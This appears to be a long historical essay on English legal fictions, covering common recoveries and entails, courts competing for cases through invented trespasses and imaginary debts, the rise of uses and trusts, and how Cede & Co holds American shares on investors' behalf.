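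A younger brother named in the original deed, however, owed his right to the giver, not to the holder, so the holder's admission in court could not give it away. He counted as a stranger, and his five years to claim the land began only when the holder's line died out. A buyer who relied on a fine alone therefore owned the land only for as long as the seller had living descendants, an interest lawyers called a *base fee*. Few buyers would pay full price for a title that could end this way, so the recovery, which also barred the later beneficiaries, was worth the extra trouble.

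### What Taltarum's Case decided

*Recovery* credits the invention of the common recovery, a type of collusive lawsuit, to churchmen who wanted to get round the mortmain statutes, which stopped people from giving land to religious houses. In its account, the judges adopted the device in Taltarum's Case in 1472 to put an end to entails. Lawyers treated that case as the origin of the common recovery for centuries. Edward Coke, the most influential English judge of the early seventeenth century, dated the device from it.

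Joseph Biancalana, in *The origin and development of the common recovery* (2001), uses the court rolls to trace the device from 1440. He found a handful of recoveries in most years of the 1440s and about a dozen a year in the 1450s. The number then grew more or less steadily, reaching 240 in 1502. His book *The Fee Tail and the Common Recovery* catalogues more than three hundred recoveries with the transactions behind them. The catalogue is useful because the court record does not show whether the parties were selling land, mortgaging it or making a new family settlement.

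Taltarum's Case began with a house and a hundred acres at Portreath in Cornwall. Thomas Trevistarn had entailed the land on William Smyth, and William's son Humphrey inherited it. Humphrey passed twenty-four acres of it to John Tregoz, who gave them back under a second entail in favour of Humphrey and his wife Jane. Jane died childless. In 1465 Humphrey "suffered a recovery", meaning that he let Thomas Talcarn win the land in a collusive lawsuit, and Talcarn passed it to Henry Hunt. After Humphrey died, his nephew John Smyth claimed the land under Trevistarn's original entail and threw Hunt out. Hunt sued him for forcible entry.

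The judges thought Humphrey's recovery barred only the entail under which he held the land on the day of the suit. The imaginary compensation replaced what he had lost, and if he was then holding under the Tregoz entail, nothing replaced his rights under the older one. So John Smyth might still have a good claim to the twenty-four acres. The judges all assumed that a recovery could bar an entail, and did not need to decide the point. The historian Frederic Maitland found the case in the court's rolls but could not find a judgment. The surviving reports are hard to follow, probably because they mix two lawsuits between the same men. Boston University School of Law's index of medieval law reports cross-refers the case to one with the parties reversed and a quite different writ.

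Conveyancers learned from the discussion that a holder who first conveyed the land to someone else and came to court only as guarantor was defending every right he had or might have, including rights under entails he had forgotten. That is why White conveyed his land to Hall before anyone sued. The double voucher did not become standard until the middle of the sixteenth century, but recoveries were much more frequent in the decade after 1472 than in the decade before, so the discussion probably made them better known. The names in later court records also follow the case, and the name Hugh Hunt probably comes from Henry Hunt.

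The guarantor in Humphrey's recovery was called Robert King. A man of that name played the part in most recoveries from 1470, until Dennis Guyer took it over in the 1480s and built up a monopoly. The guarantor was known as the "common" vouchee because anyone could hire him. Guyer charged fourpence, a small part of the total cost, since the parties also paid their attorneys and the officers of the court. By the eighteenth century the officers earned enough from recoveries that reformers suggested ways to compensate them if the procedure were abolished.

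### Clauses against recoveries, and the land Parliament exempted

Landowners who wanted their entails to last began adding clauses to their deeds to prevent recoveries. The Ames Foundation's *Estates and Future Interests 16th and 17th Century Style*, a Harvard lecture outline, gives the pattern: the land goes to A and his descendants until A attempts to transfer it, and then to B. If the clause worked, A would lose the land to B as soon as he took the first step towards a recovery, before the lawsuit could be completed.

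The judges refused to enforce clauses that forbade recoveries. In Mary Portington's Case (1613), which Coke reported, they held that the power to suffer a recovery was inseparable from owning an entail. A clause removing that power was void because it contradicted the gift, just as a ban on ever selling land would contradict a gift of it in fee simple. The judges could also say that a recovery did the heirs no wrong, since the law supposed that the crier had compensated them.

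This reversed the purpose of *De donis*. Parliament had created entails so that "the Will of the Giver" would be observed, but judges now struck out the giver's express words as contrary to the nature of an entail. By then the fiction had produced a rule of substantive law, under which no deed could take away a power that had begun as a trick for avoiding the statute.

An Act of 1542 (which received royal assent in May 1543) protected land that the king had given in tail and that would return to the Crown if the family died out. A recovery of such land barred neither the descendants nor the Crown. The Act's long title refers to "fayned recoveries", so Parliament knew they were a pretence. By exempting only the king's gifts, it left everyone else's open to the device, which is hard to read as anything but acceptance. The exemption outlived recoveries themselves, and Parliament did not repeal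 the last of it until 1969. Parliament also protected some family land. An Act of Henry VII stopped a widow from suffering a recovery of land that her husband had settled on her, and one of 1572 stopped people who held land only for their own lifetime from using a recovery to defeat those who came after them.

### How families tied the land up again

The Act of 1572 helped conveyancers design the strict settlement as a replacement for the unbreakable entail. Since the holder of an entail could always bar it, conveyancers made sure that most of the time no adult held one.

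The Ames Foundation outline gives the example of a landowner who holds an estate for life and whose eldest son, Thomas, is next in line with an entail. When Thomas turns 21, both convey their interests to the family solicitor, who bars the entail and obtains the fee simple. The solicitor then conveys the land back to be held in a fixed order. The father holds it for life, followed by his wife if she survives him. Trustees then hold it for a term, usually ten years, to pay the father's debts and raise lump sums for the younger children. Thomas holds it next, but now only for life. The land then goes to Thomas's eldest son, who is not yet born, with an entail, and after him to other relatives.

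After this nobody alive could sell the estate outright. The father and Thomas had only life interests, and the first person able to bar the entail would be the grandson, about twenty years after his birth. But if Thomas also owned the right to the land after all the other interests ended, he could merge it with his life interest and destroy the claim of a son not yet born. Conveyancers therefore added trustees whose only task was to preserve that claim. Such trustees appear by 1600, though the courts did not firmly uphold them until *Mansell v. Mansell* in 1732.

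When the grandson came of age, he could in principle free the land. But a common recovery had to be brought against whoever held the freehold, and he did not hold it while his father or grandfather was alive. He could levy a fine on his own, but that gave a buyer only a base fee. He also tended to be short of money. In one illustrative account, he asks his father to pay for a season in London, and his father agrees, provided that they visit the solicitor first. There they bar the entail and sign a new settlement, which leaves the son with a life interest and gives the entail to his own unborn son. At 21, the grandson thus gave up the power to take full ownership in return for an income. Families repeated this in each generation, using the common recovery to renew entails although it was a device for escaping them.

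The arrangement depended on father and son both being alive when the son turned 21, but many eighteenth-century fathers died before then. According to the Ames outline, nobody has worked out how often families resettled their land or what fatherless heirs did. The outline suggests that custom, or their mothers, probably persuaded many of these heirs to resettle anyway. It also offers a guess that bankers lent to life owners who could not mortgage the land, expecting the trustees to repay the loans after the borrower's death.

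Judges limited how far settlements could control the future. Lord Nottingham, who as Lord Chancellor ran the main court of Equity, defined a perpetuity as a settlement whose later interests no holder could bar. He said in the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* that such settlements "fight against God, for they pretend to such a Stability in human Affairs" as nature does not allow. In the same case, he upheld a clause that a recovery had failed to defeat. The earl of Arundel had settled certain property on his second son, Henry, but it was to pass to a younger son, Charles, if the childless eldest brother died in Henry's lifetime and Henry inherited the earldom. Henry suffered a recovery and bought out the trustee's interest, and when the eldest brother died, he refused to give the property up to Charles.

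Nottingham decided for Charles because the event had to happen within one lifetime or not at all, and a man should be able to provide for foreseeable contingencies in his own family. His successor reversed the decision, and the House of Lords restored it in June 1685. Nottingham had declined to fix a limit in advance, saying he would stop wherever he saw a "visible Inconvenience". The later rule set the limit at the lifetime of somebody already living plus 21 years. This allowed a settlement to last until an unborn grandson came of age, and great families went on renewing theirs until after the Second World War, when heavier taxes made them unattractive.

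## How English courts used false pleadings to take each other's cases

Denison brought his staged claim to White's land in the Court of Common Pleas because that court alone heard the old actions for freehold land. It was one of three common-law courts at Westminster, and in principle each heard its own kind of case. The Common Pleas heard disputes between the king's subjects, mostly about land and debts. The King's Bench dealt with crimes and other matters that concerned the king, including trespass, which meant a wrong done by force, such as breaking into someone's field. The Exchequer dealt with the king's revenue.

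Klerman writes in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law* (2007) that by 1600 a plaintiff could take nearly any claim about property, contract or injury to whichever of the three courts he preferred. Others put the full overlap later, towards the end of Charles II's reign in 1685. Lawyers redistributed the work without a statute, by making false statements in the opening papers of a lawsuit, which the judges accepted. A series of Acts ended the practice between 1832 and 1852.

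### Why the courts wanted more cases

Litigants paid fees at every stage of a lawsuit, some to the clerks and some to the judges. In 1524–25 an ordinary judge of the King's Bench or Common Pleas received an average of £120 in salary and £248 in fees. By 1797 salaries had grown, and fees made up less than a fifth of an ordinary judge's income. The chief justices of both courts still received 37% of their income from fees.

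A chief justice also profited from appointing the court's officials, since he could sell a post or give it to a relative. John Fyneux, who presided over the King's Bench from 1495 to 1525, made his son-in-law John Rooper chief clerk. The Rooper family grew rich from the office and kept it until 1616.

Fyneux's court needed the business because, from about 1460, litigants had been leaving the common-law courts for the Chancery, the Lord Chancellor's court of Equity, which was quicker at bringing defendants before it. But the judges of the King's Bench could not just announce that they would hear debts. *Surviving Fictions*, an American law review article, explains that Parliament legislated on procedure only occasionally and that judges did not openly claim the right to change it. They stretched the existing rules instead.

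### A Norfolk debt in the King's Bench

Suppose a Norwich draper named Edmund Larke, around 1600, has sold cloth on credit to Robert Mason, a Norfolk farmer, who owes him £60 and will not pay. The claim belongs to the Common Pleas. To start there, Larke must buy a royal writ from the Chancery, which also runs its own court. The price rises with the debt, from 6s. 8d. for a claim of £40 to 10s. for £100 and £5 for £1,000.

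Two old rules gave Larke a cheaper way into the King's Bench. The court needed no Chancery writ to try any trespass committed in the county where it sat. It could also hear any kind of claim against a prisoner in its gaol, because he was already before the court. If Larke could have Mason arrested for a trespass, he could then sue him for the debt.

*Blackstone's Commentaries* (Tucker, 1803) reprints Blackstone's 1760s account of the procedure with notes for American lawyers. Larke's attorney first complains that Mason broke into Larke's land in Middlesex, the county that contains Westminster. Larke need not own any land there, and Mason may never have been to the county. On this complaint the court issues a *bill of Middlesex*, which orders the county's sheriff to arrest Mason and bring him to Westminster on a fixed day to answer for the trespass. The bill was named after the county where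 the judges were sitting, so when they moved to Oxford in 1665 because of the plague, they issued bills of Oxfordshire.

The sheriff of Middlesex cannot find Mason, who is at home about a hundred miles away, and reports *non est inventus* ("he has not been found"). The court then sends an order to the sheriff of Norfolk. Lawyers called this order a *latitat*, Latin for "he lurks", after its claim that the defendant "lurks and wanders about" in the second county. By Blackstone's time attorneys skipped the first steps and asked for the latitat at once, and the court assumed that a bill had been issued and a search made, though neither had happened.

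Once the Norfolk sheriff arrests Mason, Mason becomes a prisoner of the marshal, who keeps the King's Bench gaol. Larke files his claim for £60, and the trespass drops out of the case. Mason never has to enter the gaol. If he appears in court or gives bail, the judges treat him as being in the marshal's custody, which allows them to hear the claim.

In smaller cases even the bail became fictitious. The two sureties who promised that the defendant would attend were John Doe and Richard Roe, who did not exist. If the defendant ignored the summons, the plaintiff could enter an appearance for him and file bail in his name. A debtor who had stayed at home was then, in law, a prisoner whom the King's Bench had released on bail.

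Larke had another difficulty. Because Mason had signed no sealed document, he could "wage his law" in an ordinary action of debt. If he swore in court that he owed nothing, and eleven neighbours swore that they believed him, Larke would lose the debt for good, whatever evidence he had.

Lawyers avoided this by suing for a broken promise instead of a debt, in an action called *assumpsit* ("he undertook"). Blackstone classes it as a form of trespass, and a defendant to a trespass claim had to face a jury. The King's Bench welcomed such claims from the fifteenth century on, but the judges of the Common Pleas, who helped review its decisions, began to overrule them. In *Slade's Case* (1602) John Popham, chief justice of the King's Bench, brought the question before a larger assembly of judges, in which he and his colleagues could vote, and the assembly decided in favor of assumpsit.

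### The Act of 1661 and the words "and also"

The Common Pleas had a brief respite after the Civil War, when the republican government abolished the Chancery's charges on writs. The charges returned with the monarchy in 1660, and the court's own attorneys promptly took claims subject to them to the King's Bench. Cost evidently mattered a good deal in choosing a court.

In December 1661 Parliament passed an Act to prevent "Vexations and Oppressions by Arrests". A defendant arrested for an invented trespass could not tell what the real claim was or how much bail he would have to find. Under the Act, nobody could demand security of more than £40 unless the true cause of the action appeared in the writ. If Larke now used the old bill of Middlesex, Mason could go free on security of £40, though he owed £60.

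Blackstone thought the Act's makers had unintentionally come close to stripping the King's Bench of its ordinary civil work. In another account, the Common Pleas pressed for the Act to stop the latitats, and Parliament agreed, but the victory lasted only until the 1670s.

The officers of the King's Bench got round the Act by keeping the trespass and adding a clause that began *ac etiam*, "and also". The sheriff was now to bring Mason to Westminster to answer a plea of trespass, and also a bill for a debt of £60. The false claim of trespass let the court hear the case, while the true claim of debt satisfied the Act and justified the arrest. The Act required the writ to state the real cause but did not forbid a false one beside it.

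A few years later Francis North, chief justice of the Common Pleas, copied the clause to spare plaintiffs there the cost of a special writ. They could now allege that the defendant had broken into their land "and also" owed them money. The Common Pleas already had jurisdiction over debt, but it had no power to take back the cases it had lost, so it used an invented trespass to compete for them.

The Chancery had also tried to resist, issuing injunctions in the later sixteenth century against plaintiffs who used bills of Middlesex, on the ground that they had not paid for a writ. But the injunctions were temporary, and a plaintiff who paid the missing charge could carry on in the King's Bench, because the Chancery was protecting its income rather than the old division of work between the courts.

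Tucker's notes show that the invented trespass was not necessary. He remarks that Virginia's courts had no similar proceedings. A plaintiff suing there on a written debt stated the real kind of claim on the back of the writ and required the sheriff to take bail for it.

### The king's imaginary debtors

The Exchequer could hear disputes about money due to the king, so plaintiffs used a writ of *quominus* to bring private debts there. The plaintiff claimed that he was the king's debtor, or held land or revenues from the king at a rent, and that the defendant's failure to pay him left him "the less able" (*quo minus sufficiens*) to pay the king. The court could then treat an ordinary debt, such as a draper's unpaid bill, as a matter of royal revenue.

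The rule made sense for real debtors of the Crown, because the king had some interest in his tenants getting paid so that they could pay their rent. The fiction extended the rule to everyone, since judges did not let the defendant object that the plaintiff owed the king nothing. Larke could have sued Mason in the Exchequer without ever having dealt with the Crown.

The plaintiff would also have escaped the oaths of Mason's eleven neighbours. A defendant who swore that he owed nothing implied that the plaintiff was dishonest, and nobody could say that of the king. The king's debtors shared this privilege when they sued by quominus, so one false sentence both moved the case to a different court and took away a defence that Mason would have had to an ordinary action of debt. Blackstone mentions the loss of this defence only in passing, in his chapter on methods of trial, but it could have mattered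 more than the choice of court to an honest farmer who had paid in cash and kept no receipt.

### John Doe's lease

The false pleadings were more elaborate in land cases. A freeholder who had lost his land was supposed to use one of the old actions in the Common Pleas, which were slow and technical. In the most solemn of them, the writ of right, the defendant could choose trial by battle. Two champions with wooden staves and leather shields fought until one gave in or the stars came out. Blackstone dates the last such challenge in the Common Pleas to 1571, though the option was still law when he wrote.

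Leaseholders had a better remedy than freeholders. A tenant who was thrown out could sue by *ejectment*, a form of trespass that went to a jury. Freeholders came to use it too, by granting a lease to a tenant who could then sue.

At first, people claiming land really granted a lease. Suppose Alice Ward claims a farm that Peter Gill occupies. She goes onto the land, leases it to a friend and leaves him there until someone removes him. The friend then sues for ejectment. To prove that his lease was valid, he must show that Ward had the right to grant it, so the jury has to decide whether the farm is hers.

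Later nobody went to the farm. Ward's attorney drew up a claim that she had leased the land to John Doe and that Richard Roe had thrown Doe out, though neither man existed. The courts did not let anyone recover land by ejectment without warning the actual occupant. The attorney therefore also wrote to Gill in Roe's name, saying that Doe had sued, that Roe had no title and would not defend the case, and that Gill would lose the farm unless he came to court.

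Gill could not defend his title in Doe's lawsuit until the court let him take Roe's place. Under what lawyers called the *consent rule*, he first had to admit that Ward had granted the lease, that Doe had entered under it and that Roe had thrown Doe out. He could then argue that the farm was his and not Ward's. If he refused to make these admissions, Roe lost by default, and the sheriff turned Gill out.

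In Mason's case the court merely ignored the truth about the trespass, but Gill had to agree to the falsehood himself. His admissions bound him only in that lawsuit and left him free to argue his own title. They removed three arguments that had no bearing on who owned the land. This is probably the most defensible of these fictions, because it put the question of ownership to a jury and wasted little time on anything else.

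The historian Frederic Maitland nevertheless imagined how the occupier might object. A freeholder like Ward already had plenty of actions. Under the old ones she could not have Gill imprisoned or outlawed to force him into court, but under ejectment she could. Gill might reasonably say he had a stake in the old procedure.

The invented plaintiff stayed in the name of the case. An 1822 law report is headed *Doe dem. John Hurrell Luscombe v Yates, Hawker, and Mudge*, where "dem." stands for "on the demise of", meaning under a lease from. Luscombe, the real claimant, appears only as Doe's landlord. Because ejectment was a kind of trespass, the King's Bench could hear it and so try title to freehold land, while the Common Pleas kept its exclusive right to the old actions, such as White's common recovery of 1817.

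### Whether competition improved the law

The work of the King's Bench grew about tenfold between 1560 and 1640, though some of that growth may have come from people suing more often rather than from cases taken from other courts. Figures for a single year better show where plaintiffs preferred to sue. In 1823 the King's Bench received 43,465 new actions, the Common Pleas 13,009 and the Exchequer 6,778. More than two-thirds of these actions therefore went to a court that formally had no jurisdiction over ordinary debts. Its judges were badly overworked, while those of the Exchequer had comparatively little to do.

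In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith wrote that this rivalry might largely explain why English courts were so good, because each had tried to attract cases "by superior dispatch and impartiality". The legal historian J. H. Baker takes a similar view of Fyneux's reforms, because he thinks the King's Bench could prosper only by satisfying litigants and the legal profession. Jeremy Bentham, by contrast, believed that fees encouraged judges to make procedure long and complicated. A. W. B. Simpson, a historian of contract law, dismissed the idea that fees influenced judges at all.

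Klerman objects that Smith and Baker overlook the plaintiff's power to choose the court. The defendant had to accept that choice, so a court that wanted more cases had a reason to be quick and effective, as Smith said, but no reason to be impartial.

Courts competing for cases may favour plaintiffs even if doing so frightens people into settling and so reduces the number of lawsuits. Klerman illustrates this with a numerical model of two courts that care only about how many cases they get. If both adopt a rule that favours defendants, plaintiffs bring 100 cases and each court hears 50. If either adopts a rule that favours plaintiffs, only 60 cases arise. Both courts would hear more cases if they both kept the first rule. But a court that switches alone gets all 60 and leaves the other with none, so both switch and each hears 30.

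If the second rule cut the total to 40, a court would not switch straight to it, because 50 cases are better than 40. Klerman then adds a compromise rule that produces 60 cases. One court gains by adopting the compromise, the other gains by going further, and both end up using the rule that most favours plaintiffs, with 20 cases each.

The law of debt offers some support. A debtor who repaid a sealed bond but forgot to have it cancelled or to get a written receipt could not rely on the payment in a common-law court, so the creditor could collect twice. The Chancery was already granting injunctions to such debtors before Parliament stopped the practice in 1705. Klerman points out that the Chancery also had a reason to do so, since the debtor paid it a fee. Its competition for defendants limited the common-law courts' competition for plaintiffs.

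To test the theory, Klerman looked at what happened when judges lost their fees. An Act of 1799 took away the fees of all judges except the chief justices of the King's Bench and Common Pleas, who kept theirs until 1825. He collected the leading contract and injury cases that three modern books discuss. Plaintiffs won 69% of the 302 cases from 1600 to 1798 and 57% of the 203 cases from 1800 to 1872.

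This fits his theory but is weak evidence for it. Railways and factories also spread in the later period, and some of its best-known rulings for defendants protected employers and manufacturers, so judges may have had other reasons to favor defendants more. Comparing all the reported cases of 1798 with those of 1800 should reduce that problem, but the results conflict. Plaintiffs' success rate fell from 56% to 40% in the King's Bench and rose from 54% to 60% in the Common Pleas, and only the fall was statistically significant. Klerman suspects that lawyers had changed which cases they settled.

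The Act of 1825 had no visible effect, even though the chief justices had the most to lose from it. Klerman attributes this to a chief justice being only one of four judges deciding each case. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if Simpson were right and fees did not matter much by then.

Even if the bias were proven, people like Mason might not have been worse off overall. Klerman counts who benefits when the plaintiff sues, and he acknowledges that a rule can look different when the parties are still bargaining. A draper who expects to collect his debts is more willing to sell cloth on credit. Win rates don't measure how many farmers got credit for that reason.

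## Legal title held by one person for the benefit of another

In a *use*, a landowner conveyed his land to friends who promised to hold it for his benefit. The friends became the owners at common law, while he went on living there and collecting the rents. Unlike a bill of Middlesex, a use required nobody to say anything false. Only the Chancery handled uses, and by 1425 they made up about two-thirds of its work, according to the Ames Foundation's *Uses and the Statute of Uses*, a Harvard lecture outline. The modern trust grew out of the use, even though Henry VIII persuaded Parliament to pass an Act against uses.

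### Land conveyed to friends

Suppose that in 1450 Walter Aske holds a manor from the king by military tenure and has three young sons. If he dies as its owner, the whole manor goes to the eldest, because the common law does not let him leave land by will. The king also takes the boy into *wardship*. Until the boy comes of age, the king, or whoever buys the right from him, keeps the profits of the land and may arrange the boy's marriage. An adult heir would pay a fee instead.

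Aske can avoid all this by conveying the manor to four friends jointly, to hold to his use while he lives and then as his will directs. When one friend dies, the other three own the whole manor, and nobody inherits. If they add new joint owners from time to time, the land never passes to an heir, so the king has no ward. After Aske's death the friends can give each younger son a farm and convey the rest to the eldest when he grows up.

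Monasteries used the same device to get round the mortmain statutes, until Parliament banned this in 1391. The device also deprived lords of their dues and widows of their legal share of land their husbands had owned. In about 1500 Thomas Frowyk, a senior barrister, estimated that half the land in England was held to someone else's use.

Lords protested against such arrangements. In a lawsuit of 1371, translated in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*, a knight named St Edmunds claimed the wardship of a dead tenant's son. The manor's new holder produced a deed that gave it outright to him and others. St Edmunds answered that they had secretly agreed to convey the manor to the boy when he came of age, and the court let him try to prove this although the deed mentioned no such condition.

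The greater danger to families was that the friends might keep the land. In about 1420 Thomas Messynden complained to the Chancellor that his father had conveyed land in Lincolnshire, worth £10 a year, to two parsons and two other men, who were to hand it over when Thomas turned 18. He was now 18, but they said that "they will hold the said lands and tenements to their own use". He asked the Chancellor for help because he had no remedy at common law.

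A case of 1464 shows how little weight the common-law courts gave the promise. A man had conveyed land to another to his own use and stayed on it. The new owner sued him for trespass, for trampling the grass and cutting down trees. The defendant's lawyer, Catesby, explained the arrangement. Justice Moyle replied that it would be a good defence in the Chancery but not in the Common Pleas, where the recipient simply owned the land.

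The Chancellor could not change who owned the land at common law, but he could order the owner to appear and imprison him until he did what his conscience required. He extended this power to anyone who received the land from the friends as a gift or bought it knowing about the use. A buyer who did not know about the use kept the land, and the beneficiary could only claim money from the friend who had sold it.

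A friend who held land for someone else could be found at fault even when he followed instructions. In 1467 a widow sued a man who had held land to her use. She and her husband had sold the land during their marriage, she had received the money, and the man had conveyed the land to the buyer at the couple's request. The Chancellor and the judges held that she could not consent while she was married, because anything a wife did might be done out of fear of her husband. A lawyer who cited the case eleven years later said that she won. The maxim that husband and wife were one person had usually worked against wives, but here it protected one at the trustee's expense.

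Buyers had the opposite problem, because the man who lived on the land and offered to sell it might not hold the title. An Act of 1484 let the beneficiary convey the land without the consent of the friends who held legal title for him, and the conveyance bound them.

### Lord Dacre's will and the Statute of Uses

The king lost more than anyone from uses, because all land was ultimately held from him and he held from nobody. An Act of 1490 gave lords the wardship of an heir whose father had been the beneficiary of a use and had died without a will, but most substantial landowners made wills. In the early 1530s Henry VIII offered the peers a compromise under which landowners could leave two-thirds of their military land by will and the Crown would collect its dues from the other third. Thirty of the fifty-six lay peers signed. The House of Commons rejected the bill in March 1532, and the king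 warned its members that he would "search out the extremity of the law".

The first peer to die after that with land held to his use was Thomas Fiennes, Lord Dacre, in September 1533. Nearly all his land, worth over £1,000 a year, was held by people he trusted. His will gave manors to his younger sons and told the holders to use other income to pay his debts and raise £333 for a niece's marriage. His heir, his grandson Thomas, was 18 and would get the rest at 24. Local juries in Kent and Sussex found that Dacre and his lawyers had made the will to cheat the king of the wardship.

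The holders challenged the finding, and the judges met in 1535 to decide whether anybody could leave the benefit of land by will. Thomas Audley, now Chancellor, had accused landowners in a 1526 lecture of using these arrangements to defraud "the good laws of this land". He and Thomas Cromwell, the king's secretary, voted with three judges that such wills were void. Five judges thought them valid, but one of the five, Port, spoke so quietly that Audley and Cromwell counted him on their side. The king sent the judges back to agree, and told them that those who thought the will void would have his "best thanks". Three judges who had thought such wills valid then changed their votes. One of the three, John Spelman, left this account, and wrote that the majority were men of great reason and also more numerous.

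Under this ruling, any family whose title came from an earlier will might lose its land, so the Commons had little choice but to accept an Act that protected such titles. Hannay (2025), in *The Origins of the Statute of Uses*, argues that the Crown was less confident than the usual account suggests. The surviving drafts include a milder bill, which Hannay dates to late 1534, when the lawsuit was under way and Cromwell seems to have doubted that he would win it.

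Where one person held land to the use of another, the Statute of Uses (1536) deemed the beneficiary to be the legal owner. If Aske's grandson conveyed the manor to four friends to his own use, the title passed straight through them and back to him. He therefore died as its owner, and the king could claim his dues. Earlier devices had let a rule stay in place while power moved away from it, but this Act moved the title to the person who already had the benefit.

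Chancery had long treated a seller who had taken the price for land but not yet conveyed it as holding it to the buyer's use. The drafters overlooked that, under the Statute of Uses, a private bargain for money would therefore transfer full title with no ceremony and no record. Parliament quickly passed a second Act requiring such sales to be made by a sealed document and enrolled within six months.

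Landowners still wanted to provide for their younger children, and in 1540 the Statute of Wills let them leave two-thirds of their military land, and all their land held on non-military terms, by will. The king kept his dues on the remaining third, as the peers had agreed some ten years before. By 1600 lawyers had found new ways round those dues, and military tenure ended in 1660. *The Statute of Uses and the Power to Devise* takes the more sceptical view that the Act of 1536, as the courts came to read it, never really stopped anyone from leaving land by means of a use.

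### How a second use became the trust

From the start, lawyers did not apply the Act to leases or to holders who had real work to do, such as collecting rents to pay a dead man's debts. The exception for leases is partly why the trust in the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* was of a 200-year lease. But a landowner who wanted a friend to hold the freehold and do nothing with it needed another method.

Chest of Books' *Equitable Estates Since The Statute Of Uses*, an old textbook chapter, describes a family dispute of 1557. Jane Tyrrel sold land to her son for £100 and conveyed it to him to the use of herself for life. The judges found two uses, one that the law implied in the son's favour because he had paid, and one that the deed added in his mother's. They held that the Statute gave legal title to the person with the first use and that the second was void, so Jane lost the land she had meant to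 keep for the rest of her life.

If land goes to Adam to the use of Beth for life and then to the use of Carl, the Act gives Beth and Carl legal title in turn. But if it goes to Adam to the use of Beth *in trust for* Carl, the Act moves the title from Adam to Beth "and goes no further", in the words of an old commentary in the Maryland State Archives. Beth then legally owns land that the grantor meant for Carl.

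Chancery treated Beth as it had once treated Aske's friends and made her hold the land for Carl. Chest of Books' *Of Uses And Trusts* explains that it was plainly unjust to deprive Carl of land meant only for him. Conveyancers could therefore separate title from benefit again by adding an extra use to absorb the Act's effect. Lord Hardwicke, an eighteenth-century Chancellor, complained that a solemn statute had ended up adding at most three words to a conveyance.

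The first people to need the second use may have wanted secrecy more than tax relief. Katherine, Duchess of Suffolk, was a Protestant who fled abroad under the Catholic Queen Mary, leaving her land in the name of a lawyer, Walter Herenden. When she came home after Mary's death, he refused to give it back, and in 1560 she and her husband, Richard Bertie, had to sue him in Chancery. *Trusts for Secrecy* (1995) discusses a case from the year before involving John Dudley, Duke of Northumberland, whom Mary had executed. It is less clear when the Chancery began to enforce second uses routinely. *The Revival of Equitable Estates in the Seventeenth Century* reports Lord Nottingham's own explanation, which rests largely on a narrow reading of the Act's first section. The Crown also had less reason to object after 1660, when it had no military dues left to protect.

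### What a bare trustee must do

The simplest trust is the *bare trust*. The trustee keeps the property separate from his own, accounts for it, passes on the income and otherwise does what the beneficial owner tells him. He has bare title, like the Roman seller who kept the Quiritary title to a slave after handing the slave over. But he also has duties, which the beneficial owner can end by asking for the property.

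*Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), a case in the High Court of Chancery, shows how far that right extends. Richard Wright, who died in 1832, left £2,000 of East India Company stock to his executors. They were to reinvest the dividends until his great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier, was 25, and then transfer everything to him. The court allowed £100 a year from the dividends for the boy's upkeep. In March 1841 he turned 21, the age of majority. He was about to marry and wanted money to set up in business, so he asked for the stock four years early.

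His family, who shared the rest of Wright's estate, argued that the will contained no gift to Daniel, only an instruction to transfer the stock when he reached 25, so he owned nothing until then. They also asked the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, to overturn the order for the boy's upkeep. Cottenham had made that order in 1835, in a more junior post, and said he had "no recollection of the case".

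He decided for Daniel. Wright had told his executors to separate the stock from everything else and hold it in trust, and had named nobody to take it if Daniel died before 25. The stock therefore already belonged to Daniel, and the will only postponed his enjoyment of it. The Master of the Rolls, who had first heard Daniel's request, regarded it as settled law that a person with an absolute right to a legacy need not wait for the date the giver chose. The trustees had to transfer the stock.

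English courts now apply the rule to groups as well. If all the beneficiaries are adults of sound mind, together own the whole benefit and agree, they can end the trust and divide the property, whatever the person who set it up wanted. They cannot do this if any of them is a child or if a share is reserved for people not yet born. Most American courts instead enforce the giver's terms. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts father had left his son money to be paid at 21, 25 and 30, and the court made the son wait.

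In most of the devices described so far, the person with the title lost power to someone who could ignore him. In a bare trust, the trustee holds the title but must follow the beneficiary's instructions, and the beneficiary can replace him or take the title. An English statute of 1996 usually lets adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the trust property direct a trustee to retire, even when they want the trust to continue. The trustee cannot reclaim the benefit of the property, because it was never his.

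The beneficiary still faces the risk, as in the fifteenth century, that a dishonest trustee will sell the property to an innocent buyer. A claim against the trustee is worth little if he has spent the money.

### Who owns the shares in an American company

Springbett claims in *How trust funds made the modern world* that nearly all shares in Britain trade on the basis of trusts. The United States has a similar system, although its lawyers do not call it a trust. Most shares in listed American companies are registered in the name of a partnership called Cede & Co.

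Cede holds title for the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a clearing house that the securities industry set up in 1973. Until then, brokers moved paper certificates from seller to buyer, and in 1968 the New York Stock Exchange had to close on Wednesdays so that clerks could catch up. Any certificates that still exist now stay where they are. When a customer of one broker sells to a customer of another, DTC changes the two brokers' balances on its books, and the issuing company's register still lists Cede.

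Suppose Ruth Keller buys 100 shares in a listed company through an online broker. The company's register lists Cede as the owner of, say, 80 million shares and does not mention her. DTC's books show 2 million of those in her broker's account, and only the broker's books show that 100 of the 2 million are hers.

When the company calls its annual meeting, the board fixes a *record date*, and only the registered owners on that date may vote. Cede therefore has the right to cast 80 million votes. DTC sends the company an omnibus proxy, which passes those votes to the brokers and banks in proportion to their balances. Keller's broker, usually through a contractor, sends her the meeting papers and a form for her voting instructions, then casts 100 votes as she instructs. If she ignores the form, stock exchange rules let the broker vote her shares on routine questions such as the choice of auditor,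 but not on the election of directors or on executives' pay. To vote in person at the meeting, she must first get a proxy from her broker.

A dividend follows the same route but requires fewer decisions. If the company declares 50 cents a share, it pays DTC $40 million on Cede's holding. DTC credits Keller's broker with $1 million, and the broker credits her with $50. Cede keeps none of the money and has no say in how anyone votes.

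Under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the American states have adopted, Keller has a *security entitlement*, a set of rights against her own broker rather than ownership of 100 particular shares. The broker must hold enough shares to cover its customers' balances, pass on payments and follow instructions, and its ordinary creditors generally cannot take the shares if it fails. Keller has no direct claim against Cede and cannot dismiss it, though she can dismiss her broker by moving her account. She can also ask for the shares in her own name, in which case DTC gives them up and the company enters her on its register.

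Few investors register shares in their own names, but shareholders of the video-game retailer GameStop did so in large numbers, many because they distrusted brokers. According to the company's March 2023 annual report, about 76 million shares, a quarter of the total, were registered directly to investors, and Cede held the rest.

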